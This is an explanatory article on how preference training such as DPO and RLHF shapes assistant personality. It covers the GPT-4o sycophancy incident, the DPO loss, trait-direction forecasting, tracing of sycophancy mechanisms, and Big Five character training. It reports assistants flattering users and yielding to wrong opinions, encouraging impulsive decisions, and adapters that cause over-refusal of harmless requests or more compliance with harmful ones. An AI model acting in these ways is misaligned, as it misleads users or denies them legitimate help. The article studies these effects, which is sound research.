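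The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the model before its release seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the users' reactions.

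OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company had designed the default personality to be supportive, and that such qualities can have unintended side effects. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the user ratings contributed.

The episode also suggests that a model can become more agreeable without becoming calmer. The model became more compliant, but it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users can evidently approve of answers that share their agitation, so rewarding approval doesn't always favour a calm reply.

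### The DPO loss

DPO makes it possible to calculate how far a preference should move a model in theory. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023. For one prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β × m )

m = log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) )

Training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible on average. The terms are:

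- π(y|x), the probability that the model in training gives to answer y.
- π₀(y|x), the probability that a frozen copy from before DPO gives to the same answer. This copy, called the reference model, is usually the model after SFT.
- m, the margin. Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since DPO began, and m is the difference between the two. Equivalently, e to the power m is the factor by which the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one have grown.
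- β, a setting that controls how far the model moves from the reference. A smaller β allows a larger move.
- σ, the function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so m is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one grow fourfold, but with β = 0.1 the loss falls only to 0.63. With a small β, training therefore continues to move the model long after the preferred answer has become more likely than the rejected one.

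The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. If both answers became ten times less likely, m would not change, and the lost probability would go to answers outside the pair. DPO can therefore shift a model's default towards text that no rater compared.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong default

Suppose one answer is warm and the other curt, and 75% of raters prefer the warm one. Three-quarters of the comparisons then push the margin up and the rest push it down, so the average loss is

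−0.75 log σ(βm) − 0.25 log σ(−βm)

This is smallest when σ(βm) = 0.75, or βm = log 3. With β = 0.1, m is 10 × log 3, and the odds of the warm answer against the curt one grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If the reference model chose the warm answer over the curt one only 1% of the time, the trained model would choose it 99.8% of the time, even though a quarter of raters don't prefer it.

The factor depends heavily on both the preference and β:

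| Raters who prefer warm | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 59,049 | 9 |

The gaps that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured are at the low end of this table. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and 52% in Community Alignment. At β = 0.1, those preferences would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35 and 2.7. These figures are rough because real answers differ in many ways besides agreement, but they show that even a weak preference for agreement could noticeably change a default.

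RLHF has the same theoretical optimum. Shapira and colleagues write it in a form that, with DPO's β, becomes

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Under the usual model of human choices, a 75% preference corresponds to a reward difference of log 3, which again gives a factor of 3¹⁰ at β = 0.1.

This formula has the same form as Bayes' rule in the selection account, so an answer the reference model could never produce would keep a probability of zero. But the formula describes whole answers rather than characters, and it doesn't explain how the network produces the new probabilities.

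### Why real training stops short

The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can set the probability of every answer independently. Shapira and colleagues list both assumptions as limits of their analysis, because in real training developers have finite data for the reward model and limited computing power for the language model.

The loss also pushes the margin m up more weakly as m grows. Its slope with respect to m is β × (σ(βm) − 0.75), which is −0.025 at the start and about −0.012 when m is halfway to its ideal value. Developers usually stop training after a few passes through the data, well before m gets close to that value.

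Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, a change that makes a curt reply to an anxious user less likely could also make a one-word answer to a factual question less likely. Comparisons that favour brevity will push against that change, so the result of training is a compromise across all the prompts.

Even so, 59,000 isn't a strict upper limit. Many datasets contain only one judgement per pair, and the loss on a single judgement keeps falling however large m becomes. The minority who prefer curt answers limit m only if the model treats their comparisons as similar to everyone else's. A model that memorises individual pairs could push some of them much further than the ideal.

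### Forecasting a shift from the training data

Anthropic also used trait directions to study fine-tuning on datasets designed to make two assistants evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination (inventing facts). Some datasets produced these traits indirectly. For example, a model trained on mistaken answers to maths questions showed all three.

Anthropic reports that activity along a trait's direction shows when training is shifting a model towards that trait. Before training, the researchers also measured how the training examples activated each direction, and from this they could predict well which datasets would bring out which traits.

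They then tested the forecast on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. They ranked examples by how much each was predicted to increase a trait, then trained models on high-ranked, low-ranked and random samples. The high-ranked examples produced more of the trait than random ones, and the low-ranked examples typically produced less. This held even after another language model removed examples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining examples were surprising, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which activated the sycophancy direction.

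A further experiment suggests that movement along the direction helps cause the change in behaviour. The researchers steered a model towards the bad trait while training it on harmful data. Because the steering already supplied the shift that the data would otherwise have produced, training changed the weights less in that direction, and the finished model acquired less of the trait. Its score on a standard knowledge test barely fell.

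None of the three traits is one of the Big Five, and the datasets contained answers to imitate rather than pairs to compare. Researchers could forecast a preference dataset's effect on warmth by projecting both answers in each pair onto a warmth direction, subtracting the rejected answer's projection from the preferred answer's, and averaging the differences. A positive average would predict a warmer model, although researchers would need to control for answer length.

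### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

Researchers have traced the mechanism of sycophantic agreement in both a base model and its post-trained version. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used factual multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers correctly when the user gives no opinion but gets wrong when the user states a wrong one.

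They looked for the responsible attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, they ran the model with the user's opinion but replaced that head's output with its output from a run without the opinion. They then measured how far the model returned to the correct answer:

recovery = (S(replaced) − S(opinion)) / (S(no opinion) − S(opinion))

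where S is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. A recovery of 0 means that the replacement did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference.

The model handles the user's opinion and the answer separately. A few "opinion heads" in the earlier layers bring in what the user believes, and "answer-retrieval heads" in later layers then retrieve an answer that the opinion has already biased. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Largely the same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, so they don't simply copy a letter or word.

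Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base model. The average recovery below is for the ten strongest heads of each kind in the post-trained model.

| | Opinion heads | Answer-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ten heads shared by both models | 7 | 9 |
| Average recovery, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average recovery, post-trained model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The opinion heads therefore existed before post-training, which roughly doubled their effect and barely changed answer retrieval. Strengthening an existing mechanism is consistent with the selection account.

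The effects also varied about twice as widely after post-training when all the early heads were included. The doubling may look larger than it is when heads are chosen for their strength in the post-trained model, because those heads will tend to be weaker in any other model. Across all the early heads, the effects in the two models had a correlation of 0.68, and regressing the post-trained effects on the base effects gave a slope of 1.33. The slope divided by the correlation is the ratio of the two spreads (1.33 / 0.68 = 1.96). For the later heads, the ratio is 1.05.

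Recovery is a share of the opinion's total effect, so its doubling shows that a larger share of that effect now passes through these heads, not that the model became twice as sycophantic. Part of the difference could come from the chat template, which only the post-trained model used. Chen and colleagues compared the model only before and after all of post-training, so SFT could be responsible as much as preference training.

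Giving way to a user also involves more than one mechanism. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", without suggesting another answer, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. The comparison with the base model covers only stated opinions, so we don't know whether this second mechanism also predates post-training.

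### What DPO did to toxic text

Andrew Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unwanted behaviour in 2024, when they used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, write less toxic text. DPO hardly changed the weights they had already found to promote toxic words. It made small changes elsewhere that shifted the activations, so that the toxic weights became active less often. When the researchers made these weights easier to activate again, the toxicity returned.

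Later work by Yang and colleagues corrected part of this explanation. Reduced activity in the most toxic neurons accounted for only a minority of the improvement, and the rest came from small changes across many other neurons. The broader finding that DPO can suppress a behaviour without erasing the mechanism behind it fits the weaker steering towards evil in OLMo 3 after DPO, although toxicity in GPT-2 is very different from personality in a modern assistant.

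### Training towards a single trait

Developers can also use preference training to shape a model's character deliberately. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes how Anthropic did this for Claude. The model wrote questions relevant to a desired trait, answered them, and ranked its own answers by how well they showed the trait, which produced preference data without human raters. In Open Character Training, a public version of the method, researchers write a description of the character, train the model on preference pairs with DPO, and then use SFT on text in which the model reflects on itself. With this method, different starting models ended up with similar characters.

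Another group of researchers adapted Open Character Training to the Big Five, which lets us see whether training one trait also changes the others. They trained ten adapters (small sets of weights added to a frozen model), one to raise and one to lower each trait. For DPO, a separate teacher model wrote both the preferred answer, which showed the intended trait, and the rejected answer. They trained an eleventh adapter as a control, with instructions to leave all five traits alone.

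In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other, both on a questionnaire and according to a model that read the answers. Other traits also changed, and the training procedure itself caused some of this, since even the control changed the model. When users wrongly disputed a correct answer, the control changed the rate of needless apologies almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did.

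The researchers raise two possible explanations for the remaining side effects. The model may have learned from human text that certain traits go together, as the selection account predicts. Or the teacher may have made the same association when it wrote the pairs, in which case the adapters were trained on several traits at once. One could test this by training on pairs in which both answers show the other four traits equally, and checking whether those traits still move.

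The effect of training on agreeableness also depends heavily on the trait's facets. The low-agreeableness adapter made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, although one might expect a less agreeable model to refuse more. The high-agreeableness adapter made it more resistant to harmful requests but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. The definition used in training included both compliance and altruism, and altruism apparently had the stronger effect.

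For neuroticism, the researchers used the post-trained Gemma 3 27B. Other researchers had found that its replies become frustrated and even desperate over puzzles it can't solve. One reply ended "Help. I am tired." Post-training therefore doesn't reliably make assistants calm. The low-neuroticism adapter reduced the frustration and the high-neuroticism adapter increased it. Reversing the sign of every weight in the high-neuroticism adapter had much the same effect as using the low one.

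In Llama, the adapters still worked well when the researchers restricted the change in each weight matrix to rank one. Such a change can add only one direction to the matrix's output, though its strength can vary with the input. A fairly simple change can therefore alter a trait. This fits the idea that training moves a model along existing directions but doesn't prove it, because the added direction could be new.

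The researchers also tried a model trained only on text from before 1930, which contained nothing about AI. They had to rewrite the trait descriptions for "a correspondent of the year 1928". The results were mixed, but some adapters clearly worked, which suggests that a model doesn't need examples of AI assistants before training can shift its personality.

All the Llama adapters were trained on top of an existing assistant model. To test how much the adapters depended on it, the researchers applied them to weighted averages of the base and assistant models. The adapters still worked in a blend only a quarter of the way from the base model to the assistant. Their effect declined in blends closer to the base model, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the adapters had failed or the model had stopped answering the questionnaire properly.
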